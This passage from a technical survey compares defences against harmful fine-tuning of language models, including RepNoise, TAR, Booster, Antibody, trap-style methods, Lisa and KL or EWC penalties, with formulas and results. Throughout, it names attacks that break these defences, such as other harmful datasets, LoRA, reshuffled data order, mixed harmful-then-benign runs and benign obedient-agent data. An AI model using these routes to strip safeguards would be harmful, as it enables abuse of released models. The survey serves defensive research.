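f(θ) − β log h(θ) + α_n · N(θ).

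The first part keeps the safe answers, and the second makes harmful answers less probable. The third, N, measures how far the hidden embeddings of harmful answers are from random Gaussian noise. It uses maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two sets of samples that is zero when they come from the same distribution. If the embeddings of a harmful answer looked exactly like noise, they would carry no information about the answer, and fine-tuning would have little to use.

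The implementation uses both harmful-data terms at every layer, computing h by applying the model's output head to each layer's activations. The harmful and safe answers share the same question, so the method masks the question's tokens and scrambles only what differs. It takes the logarithm of h because h can grow large enough to outweigh the other terms. The printed formula and the pseudocode attach the two weighting constants to opposite terms, so it is unclear which harmful-data term has the reported weight of 1 and which has 0.001.

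In the main experiment, Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7b-Chat and then trained it for one epoch on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful BeaverTails examples. With a batch size of eight, this took 125 or 1,250 steps. The scores below are the average probability, from 0 to 1, that a classifier assigns to the answers being harmful, which is a different metric from the harmful score. All four models scored 0.05 before the attack.

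| Model | 1,000 examples, rate 3e-5 | 10,000 examples, rate 3e-5 | 1,000 examples, rate 8e-5 | 10,000 examples, rate 8e-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Vaccine, ρ = 10 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| First two parts of the loss only | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The third row, which matters most for the theory, shows that making harmful answers improbable gave some protection against the weakest attack and none against the others, so the noise term provides nearly all the protection. The protection also depends on layer depth. When Rosati and colleagues froze layers 0 to 10 during the defence, the protection disappeared and the weakest attack reached a score of 0.73. Freezing layers 20 to 31 left the score at 0.10.

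RepNoise also did little harm to the model's general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 46% to 45%. The defended model learned five harmless text-generation tasks as well as the undefended one, as measured by how many words its output shared with reference texts.

In the main experiment, the defender trained on the same harmful examples as the attacker, which Rosati and colleagues call the best case. When they used 5,000 examples for the defence and a different 5,000 for the attack, RepNoise scored between 0.08 and 0.12, so memorising the attacker's examples does not explain the effect. Leaving out whole categories of harm, such as crime or violence, also made little difference. But all of this data came from BeaverTails. Switching the attack to HEx-PHI, another set of harmful questions, could break the defence, and so could a thorough search over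 learning rates and more data.

Some of the harmfulness scores may also be low because the answers were disfluent. In a separate test at eight learning rates, the attacked RepNoise model produced disfluent answers at three, all with a harmfulness of 0.00. The undefended model did so only at the highest rate. A defence that leaves the attacker with gibberish has still succeeded, but not in the way the theory describes.

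### TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues consider an attacker who has the released weights. The attacker can change the model freely but has limited compute, for instance enough for 500 training steps, and will not use a large fraction of the compute that pre-training took. Much of their work aims to remove the model's specialist knowledge about biological, chemical or cyber weapons and prevent it from relearning that knowledge, whereas the defences above, RepNoise and Booster, protect refusals.

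The method first installs an ordinary safeguard, which need not survive fine-tuning. It trains the embeddings of hazardous text to point in random directions. The second phase then repeats the following cycle 750 times:

1. Starting from the current weights, run a simulated attack of 64 steps on hazardous text, or on ordinary text followed by hazardous text.
2. At several points along the run, measure how well the model resists on hazardous examples that the simulated attacker did not train on.
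3. Return to the weights from before the attack and update them to improve that resistance, while keeping general ability.

Differentiating through 64 steps of training would take far too much computation, so TAR treats the change in the weights caused by the attack as a constant. It computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. It also treats intermediate points in each run as shorter attacks, so one 64-step run supplies attacks of many lengths.

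The objective has the form

λ_TR · (average of R over simulated attacks) + λ_r · r(θ),

where R is low when the attacked model still resists, and r, the retain loss, protects general ability. The retain loss combines ordinary language-modelling loss on general text with the squared distance between the model's hidden embeddings and those it had at the start of the second phase.

Tamirisa and colleagues used negative entropy for R instead of the obvious choice, −h, which rewards a high harmful loss after the attack. They found that with −h, the model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply in the first few steps, but the loss was low again later in the run. With negative entropy, the loss stayed high along the whole simulated run. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability evenly over all possible next tokens. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the maximum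 entropy is ln 128,256 ≈ 11.76, and a model at that maximum also has a harmful loss of 11.76 per token. In one test on a biosecurity model, the attacker's loss never fell below 7 in 1,000 steps, about fifteen times the length of the simulated attacks.

The evaluation used WMDP, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge. Random guessing would score 25%. The attacks varied in data, optimiser, learning rate and batch size, with 26 in biosecurity and 24 in each of the other fields. General ability is accuracy on MMLU subjects outside the restricted field. All results are percentages.

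| Field | Hazardous knowledge, undefended | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks, average | General ability, undefended | General ability, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

Older methods for removing knowledge did much worse. One of them, RMU, reduced biosecurity accuracy to 31.2%, but the attacks restored it to 64.9%. However, TAR lowers general accuracy by an average of 10.6 points even before an attack. A smaller λ_TR reduces this loss. With λ_TR at 1 instead of 4, general accuracy in the biosecurity experiment was 62.5%, and biosecurity accuracy after the attacks was 39.9%.

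Averages also overstate how well a defence works against someone who holds the weights, because such an attacker can try every recipe and keep the best result. One successful attack out of 26 is enough. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR was less reliable against LoRA and against some learning rates outside its training range. All the simulated attacks had trained the full set of weights.

The results were much weaker for refusals, where R rewards the attacked model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. After five fine-tuning attacks that used 541 harmful conversations, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% against the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before the attacks, the rates were 31.4% for TAR and 14.7% for the original model. TAR therefore lowered the jailbreak success rate by 8.6 points after tampering but raised it by 16.7 points before tampering.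 It also reduced the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, from 8.1 to 6.3.

### Booster

Booster is designed for hosted fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues had found that training on harmful examples makes h fall quickly, whereas training on SST2 raises it slightly. They decided to aim at the speed of that fall, with the objective

f(θ) + λ(h(θ) − h(θ′)).

A training step needs three forward and backward passes:

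1. Compute ∇f(θ) on a batch of alignment examples.
2. Compute ∇h(θ) on a batch of harmful examples.
3. Move the weights temporarily to θ′ and compute ∇h(θ′) on the same harmful batch.
4. Return to θ and update it with ∇f(θ) + λ(∇h(θ) − ∇h(θ′)).

The exact gradient would also include second derivatives, because θ′ depends on θ. Booster ignores them, much as TAR does.

Huang and colleagues first tried a term like TAR's, maximising the harmful loss after the simulated step. Training became unstable. The loss grew uncontrollably, and the model ended up repeating a single word whatever the prompt. Booster's term avoids this problem because raising h(θ) and h(θ′) together does not improve it.

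The trained models look like model B. Over 10,000 steps of ordinary safety training, h rose from 1.582 to 3.920, but under Booster it reached only 1.736. Models trained with either method learned the safe answers almost perfectly, with f below 0.02. Huang and colleagues call Booster's low h a strange phenomenon and conjecture that the penalty changes how learning safe answers affects harmful ones. A simpler explanation may be that the penalty contains h(θ) with a plus sign, so every update includes a term that pushes down the harmful loss at the current weights.

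A model can evidently refuse reliably even when harmful answers are not very improbable in absolute terms. After Booster's safety training and fine-tuning on clean SST2 data, the harmful score was only 1.9. This fits the weak results from RepNoise's first two loss terms, where a high h alone gave almost no protection.

The main experiment uses the common test bed, but with batches of ten, 5,000 harmful examples for the simulation, and 1,000 test prompts. The table gives harmful scores after the customer's fine-tuning.

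| Harmful ratio | Ordinary alignment | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | 21.9 | 20.7 | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 0.15 | 49.3 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 25.5 |
| Average | 33.58 | 31.02 | 28.20 | 10.94 |

Booster's average is 17.26 points below Vaccine's and 20.08 below RepNoise's. Its average accuracy on SST2 was 93.0%, compared with 90.4% for ordinary alignment. The paper's introduction gives the gaps with Vaccine and RepNoise as the maximum, but they are wider in another of its experiments. There, Booster averaged 23.3 over uploads of 500 to 2,500 examples at p = 0.1, 22.0 points below Vaccine and 25.7 below RepNoise.

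RepNoise may work better than its column suggests. Huang and colleagues tried five values of ρ for Vaccine but ran RepNoise with the settings published by Rosati and colleagues, who warn that the method is sensitive to such choices. Rosati and colleagues had also trained a finished chat model, whereas Huang and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on an unaligned one.

Booster's benefit also depends on the customer's task. On GSM8K at p = 0.1, its harmful score was 9.5 and Vaccine's was 10.5, too close to separate them. On AlpacaEval, Booster barely helped, scoring 36.7 against 40.7 for ordinary alignment. The benefit was larger on other base models. Booster scored 1.6 on Qwen2-7B, against 25.5 for ordinary alignment, and 11.2 on Gemma2-9B, against 64.3. Safety training with Booster took 1.86 hours, compared with the usual 0.54.

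Booster's protection weakens as fine-tuning runs longer. With 2,500 uploaded examples instead of 1,000, and therefore 2.5 times as many steps, its harmful score at p = 0.1 rose from 8.3 to 50.9. As one would expect from its objective, Booster slows the attack considerably but does not limit how harmful the model can eventually become.

### Antibody's flat harmful loss

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, reach almost the same penalty from another direction. They want the safety-trained model to sit where the harmful loss is flat, so that harmful examples produce small gradients and barely move the weights. They define sharpness as

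s(θ) = h(θ) − min h(φ), over all weights φ within a distance ρ of θ.

s(θ) is the largest drop in harmful loss that an attacker could get by moving the weights no further than ρ. Finding the true minimum is impractical, so the method takes a single normalised step of length ρ, which turns s(θ) into Booster's h(θ) − h(θ′).

What remains new is the weight on the penalty. Booster fixes λ in advance. Antibody recalculates it at each step so that every update reduces sharpness by at least a required amount. With the recommended setting for that amount, the rule simplifies to

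λ_t = max{0, ξ − (∇s · ∇f)/‖∇s‖²}.

The dot product ∇s · ∇f is positive when learning the safe answers already flattens the harmful loss. Suppose ξ = 5 and ‖∇s‖² = 4. If the dot product is 8, the weight falls to 5 − 8/4 = 3. If it is −8, because the two aims conflict, the weight rises to 7. If it is 0, because the two gradients are unrelated, the weight stays at 5, which is Booster's default. Antibody's ρ of 0.1 also equals Booster's default α.

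Antibody also adds a refusal term at this stage, which trains the model to keep giving a generic refusal when its weights are perturbed to θ′. This term is mainly meant to support the method's second half, which reweights customer data during fine-tuning.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on GSM8K with p = 0.2. Ordinary alignment had a harmful score of 23.94. The flatness penalty alone reduced it to 13.02 and raised accuracy from 10.9% to 16.0%. The full two-stage method reached 1.24, so most of the remaining improvement came from the parts that work with the fine-tuning stage. Booster scored 9.06 under the same conditions, which is better than the flatness penalty alone. On AGNEWS, however, giving Booster the adaptive weight lowered its score from 15.88 to 8.97. The evidence that adapting λ helps is therefore mixed when the provider does nothing during fine-tuning.

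The refusal term is no better by itself. Adding it to Booster lowered the harmful score from 9.06 to 5.34 for a customer with 1,000 examples, but raised it from 44.49 to 48.45 for a customer with 2,500.

Nguyen and colleagues provide direct evidence for the mechanism, at least at the start of an attack. They measured the gradient of each training example just before fine-tuning. After Antibody's safety training, harmful examples had smaller gradients than benign ones, and smaller gradients than they had after ordinary safety training. But they acknowledge that small gradients can add up over many updates.

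In the theory behind RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues model the probability that training will reach harmful weights from the released ones. In their simplified formula, larger gradients along the way make this less likely. Antibody instead relies on small gradients to stop the attacker. These can't both be general explanations of why fine-tuning fails. Rosati and colleagues drop the random part of training from their formula and set another term to zero, so their theorem is better read as a motivation for adding noise than as a guarantee. Antibody's argument is more convincing over a short run at a fixed learning rate, because the size of the gradient then directly affects how far the weights move.

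### Making harmful training damage the model

The remaining defences are designed to make harmful fine-tuning also damage the model's general ability, so that anyone who removes the refusals gets a model that is useless for other tasks too. They do not aim to keep the model safe through the attack.

CTRAP (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets this up with the same simulated step as Booster. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the developer moves the weights to θ′ and trains the model at that point to answer ordinary prompts with a fixed string, such as the word "error" over and over. In the notation used above, the method adds a term

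λ · c(θ′),

where c is the loss on everyday conversation prompts paired with the fixed string. The loss applies only at the perturbed weights, so the released model should still converse normally. An attacker who trains on harmful data moves the weights towards θ′, and the model's answers to all prompts begin to collapse.

*Self-Destructive Language Model* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) proposed SEAM, which has the same aim but works on the gradients. It trains the model so that the gradients for harmful data and ordinary tasks point in opposing directions. A fine-tuning step that lowers the loss on harmful data then raises the loss on ordinary tasks. Unlike CTRAP, SEAM does not have to specify what the broken model will output.

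In self-degraded defence (SDD), the developer trains the model to respond to harmful prompts with fluent, high-quality answers about something unrelated. This training doesn't require any simulated fine-tuning steps. An attacker who later fine-tunes the model to answer the harmful prompts makes those high-quality answers less probable, and the method relies on this also reducing the model's general ability.

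All three change what an evaluation has to measure. A low harmful score after an attack could mean that the model still refuses or that it outputs nonsense, because the usual classifier marks both as harmless. Evaluators would also have to test the model's ordinary abilities, which should collapse after harmful fine-tuning but not after harmless fine-tuning.

TAR provides some evidence about this, although it was not designed as a trap. When TAR kept hazardous knowledge low after an attack, the model's general accuracy was also low. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because they see preserving a stolen or tampered model's usefulness as the attacker's problem.

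That argument holds only if the damage is hard to repair. An attacker who holds the weights can train on ordinary text after the harmful data, or mix the two from the start, until the model is fluent again. A trap built by simulating a single step on purely harmful data was not trained against such attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues found that a similar attack, with harmful text for the first 40% of the run and ordinary text for the rest, broke earlier versions of their method, TAR.

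### Customers with harmful data by accident

Huang and colleagues think that most fine-tuning customers with harmful data have simply failed to clean it. If they are right, a trap is a problem for a fine-tuning service, because the customers most likely to set it off are not attackers.

A company might upload 1,000 customer-service transcripts, 50 of which contain abusive or dangerous replies, giving a harmful ratio of 0.05. Over 20 epochs, training would process those 50 examples 1,000 times in total. With ordinary alignment, the company gets a model that does its job but has become less safe, whereas a trap that works as intended may leave it with a model that can't do the job. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that TAR could similarly lead to poor performance for a benign user whose data include text from the restricted field.

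One advantage of the visible failure is that a provider who checks only accuracy on the customer's task would notice it, and could tell the customer to clean the data and start again. This makes a trap tolerable as an alarm in a hosted service if someone tests the model before deployment and the customer doesn't pay for the wasted run. Nobody performs that check for people who download released weights, and the cause of the collapse may be hard to find.

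The trap responds to the direction in which the weights move, not to the number of harmful examples, so collapse may not require a substantial amount of harmful data. It may also be partial, which could look like an ordinary disappointing result. A sudden collapse that occurred only with a substantial amount of harmful data would be much more useful. Harmless data make the problem harder, since Qi and colleagues weakened safety training with innocent obedient-agent conversations. If such data move the weights towards θ′, a customer with entirely clean data could trigger the collapse. If they do not, an attacker could use them to remove refusals without triggering it.

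TAR's test of harmless fine-tuning is reassuring but limited. Tamirisa and colleagues trained the biosecurity model on economics texts, and its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on hazardous knowledge rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, they used a learning rate of 2e-6, a tenth of the lower rate in the simulated attacks, and economics has little overlap with biology. Fine-tuning on a medical company's own biology data would be a harder and more relevant test.

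### How closely the simulation has to match the attack

Every method in this family assumes that the developer's harmful examples and training steps resemble the attacker's. The evidence on examples is fairly good inside one dataset. Booster needed surprisingly few of them: with 50 harmful examples for the simulation, the harmful score was 5.1, and with 5,000 it was 4.0. With 20 or fewer it was between 54.0 and 65.9, far worse than the 33.7 of ordinary alignment. Probably the model learned to resist those particular examples and nothing more general. (The run with 5,000 examples used the default settings, which gave 8.3 elsewhere in the paper, so differences of a few points mean little.)

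Overlapping data could have inflated results like these. Huang and colleagues write that the simulated and real harmful examples were different, but Nguyen and colleagues found overlaps between the published sets for alignment, attack and testing, and built three separate ones. Booster still worked on the separate sets, scoring 14.3 on SST2 at p = 0.2 against 36.3 for ordinary alignment, about the same proportional reduction as in the original experiment. Vaccine scored 44.2, worse than ordinary alignment. Separating the sets solves only part of the problem, because all three still come from BeaverTails.

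The results are worse outside that family of data. RepNoise failed on HEx-PHI, even though that dataset, like the one used to train the defence, consists of harmful questions and answers. A defence trained on questions also gave no protection against training on toxic text. Rosati and colleagues concede that a defender is unlikely to have data that closely match an attacker's. TAR did better. Models defended with it had low accuracy on hazardous questions after most attacks that used biology texts from a source not used in the defence's training, perhaps because specialist knowledge in one field is a narrower target than everything a person might call harmful.

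The simulated steps are a cruder approximation than the data. Booster simulates one step, while the default customer's run takes 2,000. The results also depend heavily on the length of that step, α. The harmful score was 4.7 at α = 0.01 and 8.3 at α = 0.1, but 72.4 at α = 0.5, more than twice the score with no defence. Lengthening the step doesn't make it a good substitute for a long attack, because the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to the loss that far away, and training can become unstable. Nguyen and colleagues also found that Booster's harmful score rose steeply when they increased the learning rate or the number of epochs.

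TAR addresses this by simulating longer runs, with some success. Tamirisa and colleagues compared simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and each increase kept the attacker's loss high for longer in a 1,000-step test. With 64 simulated steps, the protection consistently lasted for about 500 real ones. Beyond that, it depended on the order of the attacker's training examples, which an attacker can easily change by reshuffling the data. An error in a software library initially hid this dependence because the test attacks reused orders from the simulated ones.

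Tamirisa and colleagues trained a version of TAR without simulating attacks that mix ordinary and hazardous text. Such attacks then restored biosecurity accuracy to 58.7%, compared with 29.7% when the simulation included one, and the average over all 26 attacks was 44.9% instead of 35.2%. They present this as good news, since a developer who learns of a weakness can patch it. Li and colleagues suspect that alignment-stage defences share a limit against attackers who adapt to them. A provider that hosts the model can retrain it when someone finds a new attack, but a developer who has published the weights cannot patch the copies people have already downloaded.

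## Constraints the provider adds while fine-tuning on customer data

An alignment-stage defence has to anticipate data that nobody has seen yet. At the fine-tuning stage, the provider has the customer's dataset in hand and runs the training, so it can change the loss that the run minimises. Write L(θ) for the loss on the customer's data, f(θ) for the loss on the alignment dataset, as before, and θ₀ for the weights at the end of safety training. Many defences at this stage minimise

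L(θ) + λ · R(θ),

where R(θ) is a regulariser that grows as the model moves away from θ₀ in some respect, and λ sets its strength. Too large a λ leaves the customer with a model that hasn't learned the task.

### Penalties for leaving the aligned model

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is an older method for stopping a neural network from forgetting one task while it learns another. Its regulariser is

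R(θ) = ½ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²,

where i runs over the individual weights. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the model's answers on the old task depend on weight i. Weights that matter for the old task become stiff, and the rest stay free to learn the new one.

Huang and colleagues added EWC to the customer's run on a model that they had aligned with Vaccine, and varied λ.

| Setting | SST2 harmful score | SST2 accuracy | GSM8K harmful score | GSM8K accuracy |
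|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the customer's run | 43.8 | 17.6 | 43.8 | 2.2 |
| No EWC | 48.2 | 93.8 | 69.4 | 20.2 |
| λ = 10⁶ | 48.8 | 93.6 | 69.8 | 21.2 |
| λ = 10⁹ | 44.6 | 92.2 | 70.0 | 19.4 |
| λ = 10¹² | 43.0 | 54.4 | 42.8 | 6.2 |

On SST2, λ = 10⁹ looks like a good compromise because it removes most of the harm that the customer's data added and lowers accuracy by 1.6 points. The strongest setting holds the harmful score at 43.0, but accuracy falls to 54.4, roughly what guessing between two labels would give. On GSM8K, none of the settings is a good compromise. At 10⁹, EWC does not improve safety, and at 10¹² the model loses more than two thirds of the accuracy it would have gained from the customer's data.

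The harmful score stops falling near 43 because a penalty for moving away from the aligned model can at best preserve that model's behaviour. Before fine-tuning, 43.8% of its answers were unsafe (first row).

The trade-off was worse in *Lisa*, where the customer uploads 5,000 examples. At p = 0.1, EWC lowered the harmful score from 51.6 to 41.8 and accuracy from 95.0 to 11.6. Accuracy so far below chance probably means that the model often failed to answer with a label. *Vaccine* gives an example in which an EWC-trained model responds to a film review with two sentences about its tone instead of the one word the customer wanted.

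The provider can also constrain outputs instead of weights. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token,

R(θ) = Σ π_θ · log(π_θ / π_θ₀),

where π_θ and π_θ₀ are the probabilities from the current and the aligned model, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two agree. If the aligned model gives a refusal 0.9 and a harmful opening 0.1, and fine-tuning moves both to 0.5, the divergence is about 0.51. Huang and colleagues tried a KL penalty at a single strength. The harmful score averaged 54.8, slightly worse than the 53.2 of ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy fell from 94.4 to about 85.3. One badly chosen λ could explain that result, and KL penalties do much better in later work.

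LDIFS penalises changes in features, which is another name for hidden embeddings:

R(θ) = Σ ‖e_l(x; θ) − e_l(x; θ₀)‖²,

summed over layers l for the same input x. *Fine-Tuning Can Cripple Your Foundation Model* (2024) proposed it to stop image models from forgetting concepts. The closest test against harmful data is the one by Lu and colleagues, described earlier, in which the harmful score rose from 12 to 59 while a penalty of this kind kept drift steady.

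Lu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on weights, training Llama3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples with a penalty on the squared distance from the aligned weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance hardly changed (0.90 to 0.88), but the harmful score rose from 8 to 73. Ordinary training on SST2, a sentiment classification task, moved the weights by more than 2, so a limit tight enough to stop the harmful learning would have stopped this training first.

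Blocking particular update directions looks no more promising. Another experiment by Lu and colleagues restricted harmful training to LoRA updates of the form BA, with one of the two vectors frozen at random values. All eight random choices produced a harmful score above 65, and the updates were almost perpendicular to one another. Many different changes to the weights seem able to make a model harmful, and most of them seem to be small.

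### Constrained fine-tuning and the first few tokens

A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so the opening of an answer largely determines the rest. A model usually goes on refusing after "I cannot" and complying after "Sure, here is". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025) argues that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of these first few tokens, and that harmful fine-tuning mainly undoes that change. The paper therefore proposed constrained fine-tuning, which protects the probabilities of the first few tokens most strongly.

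For token t of a customer's answer, let r_t be the log of the ratio between its current probability and its probability under the aligned model. The loss is

−Σ (2/β_t) · log σ(β_t · r_t), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Its gradient is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient with each token's term multiplied by 2σ(−β_t · r_t). This factor is 1 at the start of the run and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was in the aligned model. Suppose training has raised the probability of "Sure" from 0.01 to 0.10, so that r_t = ln 10. With β_t = 2, the factor is 2/101, or about 0.02, and learning on that token has nearly stopped. With β_t = 0.1, the factor is 0.89. The provider uses large values of β_t for the first few tokens and a small one for the rest.

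Lu and colleagues call the method DeepAlign. In their experiments, it reduced the average harmful score over four customer tasks from 70.7 to 25.1 at p = 0.1, and average accuracy from 78.1 to 76.0. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit on Llama3-8B-Instruct. The harmful score fell from 27.6 to 17.6 on GSM8K, but only from 34.2 to 29.3 on SST2, where accuracy also dropped from 94.5 to 87.8. Lu and colleagues suggest that accuracy losses like this occur because the answer in a classification task is only a token or so long, so the constraint applies to exactly the tokens that the customer wants to change.

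In both papers, accuracy on GSM8K was higher with the constraint, rising from 64.7 to 67.6 in one and from 82.8 to 88.0 in the other. These newer models can probably already do school mathematics, and fine-tuning on a thousand examples makes them slightly worse at it. The tradeoff between safety and accuracy is therefore sharp when the aligned model can't yet do the customer's task, but may disappear when it can.

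### Mixing in alignment data

None of the penalties so far shows the model a harmful prompt with a safe answer. SafeInstr does this in the simplest way, by adding safety examples to the customer's dataset. With n customer examples and m safety examples, the run minimises

(n · L(θ) + m · f(θ)) / (n + m),

so the alignment loss counts in proportion to m.

VLGuard works on the same principle, and Huang and colleagues tested it by mixing 500 alignment examples into 1,000 from the customer. The harmful score averaged 52.3 across five harmful ratios, against 53.2 without mixing. (The paper prints an average of 60.2 for VLGuard, which does not match the values in that row.) *Lisa* reports a larger benefit with 5,000 customer examples, 43.3 against 48.3. Accuracy did not suffer in either experiment. The main drawback is the extra training steps, since adding 500 examples to 1,000 makes the run 50%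 longer at a fixed number of epochs.

### Lisa

Lisa also trains on both datasets but keeps them apart. Huang and colleagues began with plain alternation, in which the provider switches between alignment data and the customer's data. This worked tolerably when both got equal time. At p = 0.1, alternating 500 steps on each gave a harmful score of 46.0, compared with 51.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. But a provider wants to spend most of the run on the customer's task. With 100 alignment steps for every 900 customer steps, the score was 48.4, which eliminated more than 40% of the improvement.

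A model with a single weight shows how alternating between alignment and customer phases can fail. Let the alignment loss be f(θ) = ½θ², which is lowest at 0, and the customer's loss be L(θ) = ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1. Their sum is lowest at 0.5. If each phase runs until it has minimised its own loss, the weight keeps jumping between 0 and 1, and a provider who stops after a customer phase deploys the model at 1. Short alignment phases make this worse, because the weight moves only part of the way back to 0 before the next customer phase begins.

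Lisa adds a proximal term, a penalty on the distance from the weights at the last switch. One cycle goes as follows:

1. Save the current weights as θ_t.
2. Train for 100 steps on alignment data, minimising f(θ) + (ρ/2)‖θ − θ_t‖².
3. Save the result as θ̃.
4. Train for 900 steps on the customer's data, minimising L(θ) + (ρ/2)‖θ − θ̃‖², and go back to step 1.

This ρ is unrelated to the one in Vaccine. The penalty pulls the weights back toward the anchor with a force equal to ρ times their distance from it. In the one-weight example, the weight settles into moving between 0.4 and 0.6 when ρ = 2, and between about 0.48 and 0.52 when ρ = 10. Because the anchor moves at every switch, the model can still travel further from θ₀ over many cycles than a fixed anchor would allow.

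Huang and colleagues observed much the same in a real model. Under plain alternation with the 100/900 split, the gradient of the combined loss fell at first and then began to grow again, and the weights were still moving considerably between switches after 20,000 steps. Adding the proximal term reduced both the gradient and the movement. They also prove that, under certain assumptions and for large enough ρ, ∇f(θ̃) + ∇L(θ) goes to zero. This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the first gradient is taken at the weights after an alignment phase and the second at the weights after a customer phase. In the example, the two gradients cancel at 0.4 and 0.6, although neither point is the best compromise, and also at 0 and 1, where plain alternation gets stuck.

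The main experiment uses Llama2-7B, SST2 and 5,000 customer examples. The scores below are averages over five harmful ratios from 0 to 0.3.

| Method | Harmful score | Fine-tune accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.3 | 95.3 |
| EWC | 42.9 | 18.2 |
| VLGuard | 43.3 | 95.3 |
| Alternation without the proximal term | 46.1 | 95.2 |
| Proximal term without alignment data | 32.5 | 87.0 |
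| Lisa | 39.6 | 94.8 |
| Vaccine, then Lisa | 32.9 | 94.0 |

The proximal term accounts for most of the safety gain, and the alignment data seem to matter mainly because they let the model's weights change without losing its refusals. Most of Lisa's remaining harmful score of 39.6 comes from the weak initial alignment, since training on alignment data alone at this stage gave 34.0. Raising ρ from 1 to 10 would have lowered the harmful score at p = 0.1 from 40.9 to 36.3 and reduced accuracy by about half a point. The accuracy loss was larger on GSM8K, where Lisa lowered the harmful score from 52.3 to 36.8 and accuracy from 22.1 to 17.9.

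The time and memory Lisa adds depend on whether the provider uses LoRA or trains all the weights. With LoRA, Huang and colleagues measured 8.3% more time and 3.14 GB more memory. When Liu and colleagues trained all the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model, Lisa increased the time from 0.19 to 0.42 hours and added 51 GB of memory. The two measurements are compatible because Lisa has to store and compare a copy of every trainable weight, and LoRA trains very few.

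Other groups report mixed results for Lisa. Nguyen and colleagues found that it cut the average harmful score over four tasks from 33.6 to 15.3 at p = 0.2. Lu and colleagues found that it cut the average only from 70.7 to 52.5. They used Lisa's published settings, but their runs lasted about 625 steps. If those settings included the 100/900 split, the model had one alignment phase at the start and never reached a second, so the runs barely tested alternation.

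### Weighting the customer's examples

A provider that knew which uploads were harmful could simply drop them. Reweighting is a softer version for a provider who can only guess. The loss becomes

Σ wᵢ · ℓᵢ(θ),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on the customer's example i, and the weight wᵢ should be small if the example is harmful. The Bayesian Data Scheduler (2025) treats the safety of each example as an unknown quantity, infers a probability distribution for it, and uses this to adjust each example's influence during the run. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it does not need to simulate an attack.

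Antibody gets its weights from the model's own tendency to refuse. For a prompt uᵢ with the customer's answer aᵢ, Nguyen and colleagues compute

sᵢ = log(π_θ(aᵢ | uᵢ) / π_θ(refusal | uᵢ)),

where the refusal is a stock sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request". Within each batch, wᵢ is exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of these exponentials. Take a batch of two in which the benign example has a score of 2 and the harmful one −2. The weights are 0.98 and 0.02, so the harmful example hardly affects the update. As the model learns the customer's task, the benign scores rise and the gap widens. The calculation assumes answers of similar length, since a long answer has a lower total probability than a short refusal however harmless it is.

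Such a scheme is vulnerable because it relies on the model that the attack is changing. If a few harmful examples get through and weaken the refusals, later harmful examples get larger weights. Antibody adds a refusal term during the alignment stage to prevent this, and it seems to help. On GSM8K at p = 0.2, adding the weights to the flatness penalty lowered the harmful score from 13.02 to 4.44, and the refusal term lowered it further to 1.24. Accuracy was 15.1%, about four points above ordinary fine-tuning. The harmful score stayed below 1.3 for every harmful ratio up to 0.25.

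Antibody's score was much higher on AlpacaEval, at 24.2, compared with 39.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. This may be because those runs lasted 100 epochs instead of 20. A combination of two older defences, Booster at the alignment stage and Lisa at the fine-tuning stage, came close to Antibody on Llama2-7B, averaging 1.8 over SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K against Antibody's 1.3. On Gemma2-9B, the combination did better than Antibody, with 2.7 against 4.7.

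The weighting adds 0.20 hours to every customer's 0.26-hour run and uses an extra 2.43 GB of memory. This makes each run 77% longer, although Nguyen and colleagues call the overhead marginal.

### Adaptive regularisation

Goel and colleagues keep the KL penalty but vary its strength with the estimated risk of each batch. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, minimise

(1 − β) · L(θ) + β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_θ₀), with β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · s,

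where s is a risk score between 0 and 1. If β_min is 0.1 and β_max is 0.9, a batch with s = 0.05 gets β = 0.14 and trains almost normally. A batch with s = 0.95 gets β = 0.86, so the update mostly holds the model where it was.

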